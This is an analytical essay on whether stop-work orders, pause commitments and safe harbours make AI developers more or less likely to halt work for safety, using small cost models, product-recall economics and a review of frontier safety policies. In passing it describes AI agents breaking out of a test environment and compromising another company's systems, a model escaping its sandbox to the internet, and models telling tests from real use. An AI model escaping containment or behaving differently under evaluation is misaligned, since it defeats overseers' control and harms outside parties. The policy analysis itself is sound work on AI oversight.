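# Whether stop-work and pause provisions for AI development make safety halts more or less likely

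## What a safety halt is and which provisions are meant to bring one about

A safety halt is an AI developer's decision to stop training, testing, using or releasing a model because of a safety concern. To make such halts more likely, governments, companies and lawyers have proposed public orders to stop, published promises to pause, and legal protection for developers that stop.

A company is six weeks into training a new model, and its engineers test a saved copy every few days. A test log shows that the model, while working on a programming exercise, found a gap in its sealed-off computing environment and reached the open internet. This may be a real sign of danger or the result of a badly configured test, and the engineers think they would need two weeks to find out which. The release is two months away, customers have signed contracts that specify the date, and tens of thousands of chips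 cost nearly as much idle as busy. Stopping will certainly cost the company money. Carrying on will cost it nothing if the test was badly configured, but if the danger is real, much of the damage may fall on people outside the company.

Competition makes it harder to stop, especially for a frontier developer (a company that trains models at or near the highest capability reached so far). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition acknowledging that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any one company from slowing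 down alone. Companies in similar positions also make different decisions about slowing down. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed some of its work, while Anthropic said that its own safeguards, if followed, made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both were preparing to go public.

### Where a halt can fall

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes model development as a series of stages that overlap a good deal in practice. Developers first collect and clean an enormous amount of data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they run the model through billions or trillions of examples, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months. This produces a base model with broad general knowledge but little polish. Post-training then prepares the base model for use. A large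 part of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, the developer's software or staff score them, and training adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Then they join the model to other software (filters, a chat window, access to the web) and deploy it, either internally for their own staff or externally for customers. After release, they monitor how it behaves and keep updating it.

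A developer that wants to stop has to choose which activity to halt. It can halt a training run, which keeps the model from gaining further abilities but leaves existing copies working. It can halt public release, which is the halt customers notice. It can halt internal use, which outsiders hardly see, though staff may be writing code and running research with a new model long before anyone can buy it. Or it can halt an evaluation, meaning a test of what the model can do. Developers use tests to find danger, but running one can itself be dangerous. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not yet have finished their safety training, and testers of hacking ability sometimes lower the safeguards on purpose. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models equipped with tools that let them act) broke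 out of such a test and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

These halts address different dangers. Withholding a model from release removes most of the danger that criminals will misuse it, and the developer can keep training and testing it internally. But withholding release does nothing about the danger in the test log, that the model may escape its environment, because the model is most dangerous where it is already running.

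Real halts have been partial in this way. OpenAI kept its largest planned training runs on hold in August 2026 but continued smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). When the company restricted its Astra models that month, other models took up most of the computing power, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January, and set a 14-day wait before using any newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also put off the full internal deployment of a frontier model, according to UNN's *Anthropic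 took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the pre-training delay, but it still counts as a safety halt because the company held work back for the sake of safety.

### Four kinds of provision

A halt is ordered if a public authority imposes it and voluntary otherwise. Only one of the four provisions directly produces ordered halts.

That one is the stop-work order, a binding instruction from a public authority to cease specified work, usually until a condition is met. A building inspector finds men digging a deep trench with nothing to hold up its sides. She posts an order at the gate, and digging ends until the contractor has put in supports and she has come back to look at them. The supports are the restart condition: what the contractor must show before the halted work may resume. (Stop-work authority, despite the name, is something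 else, namely the standing right of a person inside an organisation to stop work that he or she thinks unsafe.)

The United States government has issued something close to a stop-work order for AI. In June 2026, citing national security, it barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. Perez writes that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government itself only restricted access, and the full stop was Anthropic's way of complying.

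A pause commitment is a developer's published promise to stop or delay work if a stated condition, called the trigger, occurs. Similarly, a company testing a new drug writes down in advance that it will stop giving the drug if more than a set number of patients suffer serious liver damage. It sets the number before anyone knows the results, when nobody yet has a reason to argue that a particular case of liver damage probably had another cause.

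Several AI developers have published policies with promises of this sort. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these policies and lists the promise to stop deploying a model as a separate element. Its March 2025 edition also lists the promise to halt development if worrying capabilities emerge before the developer has safeguards for them.

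A safe harbour changes the consequences of stopping by shielding a party from a stated liability if it meets stated conditions. In many places, a patient cannot sue a doctor who helped them at the roadside over an ordinary mistake if the doctor acted in good faith and took no payment. Lawmakers adopt these rules because they fear that doctors would otherwise drive past. An AI developer also has reasons not to stop, because halting reveals that it had a problem and exposes it to lawsuits, investigations and investor claims. A safe harbour for halts might provide that a customer cannot claim damages for late delivery if the developer stopped over a documented test result and reported it to a regulator within a week.

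A justification defence is a legal argument, made once somebody has sued, that the danger averted warranted conduct that would otherwise be a breach or a wrong. For example, a contractor might send his crew home because the ground under the crane has shifted, and then miss the completion date in his contract. If the client sues, the contractor can admit that he was late and argue that the danger justified it. Whether he wins depends on the contract, its governing law and how the court assesses the ground. A developer can check whether it meets the conditions of a safe harbour before deciding to stop, but with a justification defence it has to stop first and find out afterwards whether a judge agrees.

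### The two errors and the three ways to backfire

Perez uses the red button beside an escalator to explain two ways any power to stop can go wrong. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. The opposite failure occurs when a rider presses the button for no good reason and the sudden stop throws other people down the steps. In AI development, the first error is a missed halt, where a developer continues despite a real danger, and the second is a needless halt, where it stops when there is no danger.

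A needless halt sometimes loses only a little time, but it can also do harm. A developer that stops everything also stops its safety research, and one that halts over a false alarm may find its staff slower to believe the next alarm. Perez notes that in some chemical plants an abrupt shutdown can cause the release it was supposed to prevent. A necessary halt can also be missed without anybody making a bad decision. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, so dangerous abilities may go undetected before release. In that case, there is no worrying log, so nobody has to decide whether to halt.

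Most changes to a stop-work rule reduce one kind of error, needless halts or missed dangers, but increase the other. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a procedure in which an automated monitor pages staff when it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Compared with a rule that lets work continue unless someone can prove the danger within 30 minutes, this procedure will halt more work needlessly but miss fewer real dangers.

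A provision can also reduce the number of useful halts, for example by leading developers to wait for an order. If a public agency has the power to stop training, the company with the odd test log can send the log to the agency, keep training, and treat the lack of a reply as clearance. The company may even prefer an order to halting on its own, because customers and shareholders can hardly blame it for obeying the law. If the agency is slow or cannot make sense of the log, the halt comes later than it would have without the agency.

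Developers may also promise less, because the more a promise could harm a company, the more carefully its lawyers will word it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies on whether their policies commit them to put development on hold when safeguards fall short. Four got 50%, the highest mark, and the other eight got 25% or less. OpenAI's policy contained the unqualified phrase "halt further development", but Meta's promise covered only models that "uniquely enable" a threat, so a danger that existing models already pose would not trigger it. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", which leaves the company free to do nothing. These policies are largely voluntary, so they don't prove that binding rules cause hedging, but they suggest how a company words a promise when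 it wants to keep its discretion.

Finally, developers can avoid looking for danger. Most triggers depend on a finding, which a company can avoid by not testing. It rarely has to cancel the test, because it can instead test shortly before release or make little effort to draw out the worst the model can do. METR's list of policy elements includes fixed timelines for evaluations and a stated intention not to underestimate what a model can do. Without these two elements, a developer can easily keep a promise to halt by avoiding the findings that would trigger it.

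### Why counting halts is not enough

The obvious way to judge a provision would be to count safety halts before and after it. The trouble is that a halt reaches the count only at the end of a chain. Leaving needless halts aside, one can write

$$H = D \times f \times h \times r$$

where $H$ is the number of halts that outsiders can count, $D$ the number of times real danger arises, $f$ the share of those dangers that the developer finds, $h$ the share of findings after which it halts, and $r$ the share of halts that become public. A provision is usually meant to raise $h$, and it may move $f$ and $r$ as well.

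Counting public halts can be badly misleading, as some invented figures show. Suppose danger arises 20 times, developers find 80% of the cases, and they halt after a quarter of their findings. That makes 16 findings and 4 halts. A strict new rule then raises the share of findings that lead to a halt to one half, but developers test less and find only 40% of the cases. That makes 8 findings and again 4 halts. If every halt is public, the public count stays at 4 while the number of undetected dangers rises from 4 to 12.

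Pauses can also become more frequent even if the models are no more dangerous and the staff no more willing to stop. In August 2026 OpenAI extended its monitoring from only the work it considered riskiest to all reinforcement learning and all evaluations involving tools, for models above a certain capability. Wider monitoring should produce more alarms and so more pauses.

Disclosure also distorts the record of halts. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentator's post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its pre-training run or will see when the run starts, so the company is the only source for both the plan and the delay. According to the same post, the prospectus for Anthropic's share listing, filed on 26 October 2026, included a delay of "more than a month" among the risk factors, and Amodei presented it as a safety measure five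 weeks later. Securities law, which has nothing to do with AI safety, seems to have prompted the first disclosure of the halt, and a private company might never have mentioned it.

Perez started from harms instead and examined how often anybody stopped them. Two language models from different laboratories independently coded 1,213 incidents from a public database of AI harms, and Perez found no stop in roughly 80% of them. Many of the incidents, such as those involving deepfakes, fraud and self-driving vehicles, concern systems already in use, so they provide little evidence about halts during training. A halt that came early enough to prevent any incident would also have left no entry in the database.

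## Working out whether a provision makes a halt more likely

The company with the odd test log can halt or carry on, and it risks losses either way. A provision that doesn't change those losses won't change the decision of a company that decides by comparing them, however stern its wording. To estimate a provision's effect, one can list the losses, work out how likely the danger must be before halting has the smaller expected loss, and see whether the provision raises or lowers that probability.

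A small decision model is enough to work out whether a provision makes a halt more likely. Its figures, in millions of dollars, are illustrative, not estimates of what a halt costs a real company. The direction of each result is more reliable than the figures because it mostly depends on how one cost compares with another.

### The halting threshold

Let $C_v$ be the cost of a voluntary halt, meaning the delay plus the exposure (the lawsuits, investigations and investor claims that the halt brings on). Let $p$ be the probability that the danger is real, and $L$ the developer's own loss if it carries on and the danger is real. $L$ includes lost business, fines and damages, but not harm to strangers that the company doesn't have to pay for. With probability $q$, a public authority orders a stop before any harm occurs, and obeying costs the developer $C_o$. Assume for now that $q$ is the same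 whether or not the danger is real, and that either kind of halt removes the danger.

A developer that halts pays $C_v$ for certain. A developer that carries on receives an order with probability $q$ and pays $C_o$. Otherwise it keeps going, and loses $L$ if the danger is real. Its expected cost is therefore

$$q\,C_o + (1-q)\,p\,L$$

Halting is cheaper when $C_v$ is less than this sum. Subtracting $q\,C_o$ from both sides and dividing by $(1-q)L$ gives the halting threshold, the probability of real danger above which the developer does better to halt:

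$$p^* = \frac{C_v - q\,C_o}{(1-q)\,L}$$

The numerator is what the developer would lose by halting now, minus what it should expect to lose from an order anyway. The denominator is the loss it risks, reduced in proportion to the chance that an order prevents it. With a low threshold, the developer halts on weak evidence, so it misses fewer dangers but halts needlessly more often.

In the base case, the delay costs 100 and the exposure 60, so a voluntary halt costs 160. $L$ is 2,000, and no authority can order a stop, so $q$ is 0. The threshold is 160 / 2,000, or 8%. The company therefore carries on if its engineers put the chance of real danger at 5% and halts if they put it at 10%. Most halts near the threshold will be needless, since 92 of every 100 halts at exactly 8% will avert nothing.

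In most places, $q$ is close to 0. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in seven. Congress has enacted no federal regime for stopping AI systems. But $q$ isn't exactly 0. In June 2026, the government used export-control powers against two of Anthropic's models, three days after the public release of one of them. That model was off the market for a little under three weeks. The same month, OpenAI delayed a release at the government's request, under voluntary agreements. A developer has roughly this much evidence for estimating $q$, which is far too little to calculate a frequency, so the developer will have to guess, as will anyone who drafts a rule for it.

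### Waiting for the order

Suppose a legislature now sets up an agency that can order halts, and developers expect an order in 30% of cases. Whether this makes them more willing to halt voluntarily depends on how much they would lose from an ordered halt.

If an ordered halt costs 160, the same as a voluntary halt, the threshold is (160 − 48) / 1,400, which is 8% again, so the agency doesn't change the developer's own decision. The possible order cuts by 30% both what the developer can save by carrying on and the loss that it risks, so the two effects cancel.

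An ordered halt could easily cost a company less than a voluntary one, since the company can say that it had no choice. If an ordered halt costs 80, half as much as a voluntary one, the threshold rises to (160 − 24) / 1,400, or 9.7%. Developers then wait, because there is a fair chance that the agency will order the cheaper halt before anything goes wrong.

An ordered halt could also cost more if it comes with a fine and a public investigation, or if the restart condition takes months to meet. At a cost of 360, the threshold falls to (160 − 108) / 1,400, or 3.7%, and the developer halts early to avoid being caught running.

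These three cases follow from a general rule. A higher chance of an order raises the threshold if $C_o$ is less than $C_v$ and lowers it if $C_o$ is greater. (The derivative of $p^*$ with respect to $q$ is $(C_v - C_o)/((1-q)^2 L)$, which has the same sign as $C_v - C_o$.) A drafter can therefore predict the direction without knowing $L$ or $q$, by asking whether a developer would rather be ordered to stop or stop unprompted. If it would rather be ordered, a more vigorous agency makes it less likely to stop unprompted. In the example where $C_o$ is less than $C_v$, doubling $q$ to 0.6 raises the threshold from 9.7% to 14%.

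An agency can still increase the total number of halts. Suppose a developer has 100 worrying findings, with the probability of real danger spread evenly between 0 and 20%. Without an agency, it halts on everything above 8%, or 60 findings. With the cheap order and a 30% chance of receiving it, the developer halts on everything above 9.7%, or about 51 findings. The agency then stops 30% of the remaining 49 or so, adding about 15 halts. The total rises from 60 to about 66, even though voluntary halts fall by about nine.

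The six extra halts don't improve safety in this example, though, so someone who only counted halts would wrongly call the agency a success. The developer missed 1.60 real dangers on average before the agency existed, and now misses 1.65. The agency orders halts as often for trivial findings as for serious ones, while the halts the developer has given up were all for findings above 8%.

### Protecting the halt or protecting the company

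A safe harbour directly reduces the penalties a developer can face for reporting a risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) says that participants in a workshop on AI risk modelling suggested such protections to get developers to report risks early enough for somebody to act. Whether this works depends on who can use the safe harbour.

If $q$ is 0 again and only developers that halt can claim the protection, their exposure falls from 60 to 10. A voluntary halt then costs 110, and the threshold falls from 8% to 5.5%.

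Now suppose that the legislature offers a blanket safe harbour to any developer that follows listed good practices, whether or not it halts. A developer that halts gets the same protection as before, so halting still costs 110. But a developer that carries on is now protected too if a disaster follows, and its loss falls by half, to 1,000. The threshold is then 110 / 1,000, or 11%. The law's sponsors could truthfully say that it protects developers that halt, but it makes halting less likely than if they had passed no law.

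This safe harbour cuts the loss from halting by about 31%. If it cuts the loss from carrying on by a smaller percentage, it still encourages halts, though less than the narrow version does; if by a larger percentage, it discourages them. Some spillover of protection to companies that carry on is therefore tolerable, but a drafter should want to know how much there is.

Older industries offer clearer examples of how large exposure can be. The drugmaker Bayer recalled its cholesterol drug Baycol in August 2001. Nobody had sued over the drug before the recall, although its label already warned of the risk. Within a year, plaintiffs had filed close to 15,000 lawsuits. *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products* (Ben-Shahar, 2005) used this case and similar ones to motivate a formal model of recalls, the closest thing in the economic literature to a theory of exposure.

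In that model a manufacturer learns privately that its product may be harmful. If it keeps selling, only a share $\pi$ of the injured users will be able to hold it liable. If it recalls the product, the public takes the recall for a confession, and every user with that kind of injury sues and wins, including some whose injury had another cause. Let further sales be worth $V$, let $p$ be the probability that the product is harmful, and let $G$ be the harm it would do to those who bought it in the next period. Let $\alpha$ be the volume of past sales relative to sales in that period. Society as a whole would want a recall when $V < p\,\pi\,G$. The manufacturer recalls only when

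$$V < p\,G\,[\pi(1+\alpha) - \alpha]$$

The bracket is smaller than $\pi$ whenever there are past sales and some injured users would otherwise have failed to recover, so the manufacturer recalls too rarely. With invented figures of 10 for $V$, 100 for $G$ and 0.8 for $\pi$, society would want a recall once the probability of harm passed 12.5%. A manufacturer whose past sales are half its coming sales waits until the probability reaches 14.3%. If past sales are twice coming sales, it waits until 25%, and if they are four times coming sales, it never recalls.

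This suggests that an AI developer's exposure depends heavily on when it halts. A company that stops a training run has no outside users of that model to alert, whereas one that withdraws a model after a year of use may have millions. So a fixed exposure of 60 is probably too high for the first halt and too low for the second.

Ben-Shahar proposes making a manufacturer's liability for past sales the same whether or not it recalls the product. One way to do this is to shield the company from liability only for products it sold before receiving the warning. Ben-Shahar adds that extending the shield to later sales would leave the manufacturer with no incentive to act on the warning or investigate it. That extended shield is the extreme case of the blanket safe harbour, where $L = 0$.

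A liability shield tied to the halt can also discourage halts if it makes them more expensive in some other way. Hua, in *Product Recall and Liability*, examined a rule that frees a firm from future liability once it has recalled a product. More customers then return the product, which may make the firm less willing to announce a recall. The AI equivalent might be many customers demanding refunds because the developer's halt has taken away their right to sue. It is also unclear whether getting the financial incentives right is always the best approach. Spier, of Harvard Law School, found that manufacturers buy back risky products too seldom even when the law makes them pay for every injury, and that a duty to warn customers after the sale, enforced through negligence law, would correct this.

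### Whether to look for danger at all

The analysis so far assumes that the developer already has a worrying log. The same incentives also affect the earlier decision to run the test that produced it.

Suppose that before any test the chance of real danger is 2%. That is well below the base threshold of 8%, so an untested model goes ahead. A test costs 5 and never misses a real danger, but it also raises a false alarm for 20% of the models that are safe. Every alarm leads to a halt costing 160. The probability of an alarm is

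$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.20 = 0.216$$

so testing costs the developer 5 + 0.216 × 160, or about 39.6. Most of this is the price of false alarms, which account for 31.4 of it.

The expected cost of not testing depends on how the law and the public treat a company that didn't know about a danger. If they are lenient, so that it loses 1,000 where a company that knew would have lost 2,000, not testing costs 2% of 1,000, or 20, and the developer saves about half its expected cost by not testing. If they punish it as harshly as a company that knew, not testing costs 40, and testing is cheaper by less than half a million dollars.

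That margin is too thin to rely on, particularly since real tests miss some dangers. If the test missed even two in a hundred, not testing would again be cheaper. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the science of evaluating the capabilities and propensities of frontier systems as nascent, and notes that developers often discover unexpected ones only after deployment. Reducing false alarms to 10% would lower the cost of testing to about 23.9, and below roughly 7.5% a developer would test even if the law were lenient toward those who did not know of a danger. Research into more accurate tests may therefore lead to more testing than many legal provisions would.

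A provision that raises the halting threshold can also make testing pointless. After an alarm, the probability of real danger is 0.02 / 0.216, or about 9.3%. Whether the developer then halts depends on the provisions in force:

| Provision | Halting threshold | Developer's choice after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | Halts |
| Order with 30% chance, costing 80 | 9.7% | Carries on |
| Order with 30% chance, costing 360 | 3.7% | Halts |
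| Safe harbour only for halting | 5.5% | Halts |
| Blanket safe harbour | 11% | Carries on |

In the two rows where the developer carries on, the test can't change the developer's decision, so a company that weighs costs won't spend the 5. Ben-Shahar's manufacturers likewise invest too little in discovering bad news because they are reluctant to act on it. The cheap order and the blanket safe harbour therefore make the developer less willing to look for problems as well as less willing to halt.

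The narrow safe harbour lowers the cost of testing to about 28.8, which is well below 40 but still above 20. It therefore gets developers to test only if the law also closes most of the gap between the penalties for known and unknown dangers. With this safe harbour, an unknown danger has to cost the developer at least 1,438 for testing to be worthwhile, compared with 1,978 without it.

### What the theory of self-reporting adds

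Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1990s. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, asked what an authority gains by letting offenders turn themselves in. For example, a factory that has polluted a river and has a one in four chance of a $400,000 fine expects to lose $100,000 on average. If the authority instead charges anyone who reports themselves a fixed fine of slightly under $100,000, the factory will report, and polluting remains almost as costly as before. The authority no longer has to track down those who report, and the factory swaps an uncertain penalty for a certain one.

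The same reasoning gives a limit on how much a developer can lose by revealing a problem and still choose to halt. A developer with an alarm at 9.3% expects to lose about 185 by carrying on. If it halts, it loses 100 from the delay, whatever the law is, and also reveals the problem. It will halt as long as the loss from revealing the problem is less than 85.

However, Kaplow and Shavell's offenders already know what they have done, whereas a developer has to pay to find out. Pfaff and Sanchirico's *Environmental Self-Auditing* (2000) takes up this harder case. It begins with the Coors Brewing Company, which carried out an expensive review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal ethanol emissions. Coors disclosed this, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never have known about otherwise.

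Their explanation is that an investigation leaves documents and potential whistle-blowers, so a firm that has looked for violations is more likely to be caught for the ones it leaves unfixed. In their worked example, the authority catches 30% of firms that have investigated and 15% of firms that haven't. If the authority wants a firm that knows about a harm to expect to pay exactly the value of that harm, so that the firm fixes whatever is worth fixing, it must set the fine at 3.3 times the harm. But a firm that never investigated faces half the chance of the same fine, so it expects to pay only half the harm. A discount of the same size made testing not worthwhile in the decision model.

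In principle, the fix is to charge a firm twice as much when it is caught if it hadn't looked. But an authority usually can't see whether a firm has looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico propose using three observable signs instead.

One is how the authority discovered the violation. Suppose a revealing document exposes 70% of the investigating firms that the authority catches, but only 20% of the others it catches. The authority can then set a low fine for violations it finds through such documents and a high fine for the rest. If the low fine is four thirds of the harm and the high fine is eight times the harm, the expected fine for both kinds of firm exactly equals the harm. (The article gives the lower fine as one third of the harm, apparently by mistake, since the calculation works only with four thirds.) An AI regulator could likewise be more lenient about a danger it learns of from the developer's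 own test records than about one it learns of from the victims.

Another sign that a provision makes a halt more likely is that it encourages disclosure. The authority charges a firm less for a problem it reports than the firm would expect to pay if it kept quiet. Since a firm can report only what it has looked for, the lower charge also gives it a reason to look. However, firms may report minor problems to draw attention away from serious ones.

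The third sign is what Pfaff and Sanchirico call inverse negligence, an extra fine for any harm that the firm would have fixed had it known. Criminal law ordinarily does the opposite and punishes a firm more harshly if it knew. For AI, inverse negligence would mean an extra penalty where an ordinary test would have revealed a danger serious enough for the company to halt. The authority would need a fair idea of what halting costs, and companies won't volunteer that information.

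Ben-Shahar is sceptical about raising penalties at all, because courts can't verify what a manufacturer privately knew, and heavier liability across the board would give it another reason to avoid any step that attracts lawsuits. This objection is strong when courts must decide what a company believed, but weaker when they must decide whether it ran a test, at least if the company's own policy says when it must run one. Test records may not show whether the testers tried hard.

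A duty to report bad results has a similar drawback. Polinsky and Shavell showed in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2006) that firms gather more information about their products' risks when they may keep the findings to themselves. If they must disclose everything, finding bad news hurts them more. The difference disappears under strict liability, where the firm pays for the harm whether or not it was at fault. A reporting duty on its own may therefore leave the authority with fewer results, so it needs to be paired with either strict liability or a separate duty to test.

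There are signs that the incentive not to look for problems affects behavior in practice. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, reports that insurers and policyholders who want to limit their liability sometimes prefer to call in lawyers rather than safety engineers, and that the findings of investigations are kept hidden so that they don't become evidence of negligence. The paper cites evidence of this in cyber insurance and predicts the same in AI.

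### What the model leaves out

The largest omission is harm to others. Suppose that the danger, if real, would do 10,000 of damage in total, of which the developer would bear 2,000. Exposure is largely money moving from one party to another, so a halt costs society closer to the 100 of delay. Society would then want a halt once the danger is 1% likely to be real, while the developer would hold out until 8%. Testing costs society 26.6 and not testing costs it 200, so the test that the developer found barely worthwhile is clearly worthwhile for society.

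*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, describes this gap in general terms, with a developer that slows down losing ground to competitors while society at large benefits. Bengio and colleagues add that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Such harms add little to $L$. A safe harbour for halting can narrow the gap but can't close it, because the base threshold would be 5% even with no exposure. Closing it would require raising $L$, which can't exceed what the company owns.

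The model also assumes that a halt ends the danger. In practice, the developer has to use the time to reduce it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a planner who chooses the pace of development for society as a whole. Safety knowledge accumulates through research that uses the same computing power that advances the frontier. The value of a month's pause then depends on how much of that power goes to safety research and how productive the research is, which is uncertain. Unlike the planner, a single developer also has rivals that may carry on while it waits.

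Engineers and managers read the test logs and make the decision, and they act for their own reasons rather than on the company's costs. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) summarises behavioural research on how people avoid knowing things. In experiments where one participant divides money with another, people use uncertainty about the consequences as an excuse for selfish choices while still appearing fair. A team that badly wants to ship might therefore skip a test that the company as a whole would gain from running. Personal motives can also favour a halt. An engineer who cares about strangers may want to stop at 2%, while a colleague whose bonus depends on the launch date may not want to stop even at 20%. Lowering the company's threshold will have little effect if nobody tells the staff, or if the person who raised the last false alarm is still being penalised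 for it.

The remaining omission changes the advice on orders. The model gave the agency the same chance of ordering a stop whether or not the danger was real, and one would hope that an agency does better than that. Suppose that it never stops a safe model and catches 30% of the dangerous ones. A developer that carries on then pays for an order only when the danger is real, and the threshold becomes

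$$p^* = \frac{C_v}{0.3\,C_o + 0.7\,L}$$

With an order costing 80, this is 11.2%. With the punitive order costing 360, it is 10.6%, compared with 3.7% under the undiscriminating agency. Both figures are above the 8% without an agency. The costly order had pushed developers to halt mainly because it might also fall on a company that had nothing wrong. An agency that makes no such mistakes reduces a developer's expected loss, since it steps in only when the developer is about to lose 2,000, and its order costs much less than that. Its orders would have to cost more than the disaster to make developers readier to halt on their own.

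Real agencies will fall between these extremes. If one stops 40% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones, an ordered halt has to cost about 296, rather than 160, before it encourages voluntary halts. The better an agency is at telling dangerous models from safe ones, the less it can rely on the cost of an ordered halt, and the more it needs a separate penalty for developers that find a danger and carry on. That penalty would also give developers a reason not to look for dangers, so the agency would have to pair it with a duty to test.

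## Writing a company's own commitment to pause

A company can raise its own cost of carrying on by publishing a promise to stop. If it then breaks the promise, it loses trust among its staff, its customers and regulators, even if the danger turns out to be imaginary. Let $B$ be what the company expects to lose in this way, allowing for the chance that nobody outside notices. With no agency able to order a stop, the halting threshold from the decision model becomes

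$$p^* = \frac{C_v - B}{L}$$

In the base case, where halting costs 160 and an ignored danger costs 2,000, the threshold was 8%. Suppose a breach would cost the company 120 if outsiders noticed it, and they have an even chance of noticing. Then $B$ is 60 and the threshold falls to 5%. But if the promise is too vague for anyone to tell whether the company broke it, $B$ is 0 and the threshold stays at 8%. Much of the drafting therefore goes into making a breach easy to recognise.

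### The main texts

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company set its own, and nobody had the power to enforce them.

Some signatories already had their own policies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the company committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. A pledge of this kind was still in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* version 2.2, from May 2025, but not in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect in February 2026. *Responsible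 Scaling Policy Version 3.4* followed in July. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025, and Google DeepMind issued the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

| Text | Trigger | What stops | Restart condition | If rivals carry on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, 2024 | Safeguards can't keep risk below the company's own threshold | Development or deployment | None stated | No exception |
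| Anthropic, 2023–2025 | Model's abilities outrun the required safeguards | Training and deployment | Required safeguards in place | May loosen the rules in an emergency (2023), or if a rival goes ahead without equivalent safeguards (from 2024) |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | "Highly capable" model, and either a clear lead or rivals that all have strong safeguards | Development and deployment, "as needed" | Strong argument that risk is contained, or safeguards that match rivals' | No duty to delay |
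| OpenAI, 2025 | Model reaches the Critical level | Further development | OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard | May relax its requirements, on conditions |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Model reaches a critical capability level | External release and some large internal uses | A company body approves the case for safety | Adoption may depend on what other companies adopt |

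### The trigger

The trigger for a pause can be a test score, a missing safeguard or an incident. A test score binds a company best when the company has fixed the test, the pass mark and the date in advance. Even then, the company can test late or not thoroughly enough, and Anthropic found small examples of both when it reviewed the first year of its policy. According to its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), one round of tests finished three days after the three-month limit. Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's best performance, such as sampling many answers and keeping the best. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and extended the limit to six months.

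A drafter can guard against late or weak testing by treating the lack of a good test as a bad result. If the company hasn't completed the listed tests by the due date, it must treat the model as having reached the threshold for a pause, so it can't avoid a pause by skipping the tests.

The drafter also has to say how sure the company must be that a model is dangerous before it pauses work. OpenAI counts a model as Critical in cybersecurity if, with little or no human guidance, it can find unknown flaws in secure systems or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said in August that it couldn't rule out that its Astra model had reached this level. Without waiting for a final determination, it paused the Astra work that didn't meet stricter security rules.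 The determination came on 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, 25 days after the first assessment. If the clause had required proof, the work could have continued for those 25 days.

However, the "cannot rule out" standard becomes less selective as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. A company in that position has to halt for nearly every new model, find a better test, or change the threshold.

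A trigger based on a missing safeguard makes it clearer what the company must fix, but the company also defines the safeguard. Anthropic's security standard for its more dangerous models originally covered every kind of insider except highly sophisticated employees working for a hostile state. In May 2025, eight days before it first activated the standard for a new model, Anthropic widened the exception to all sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger at that level came from the public finding ways around the safeguards. That may well be right, but a company struggling to meet its standard could make the same change for a worse reason. One remedy is to apply any weakening of the standard only to models whose training begins after the company has published the change.

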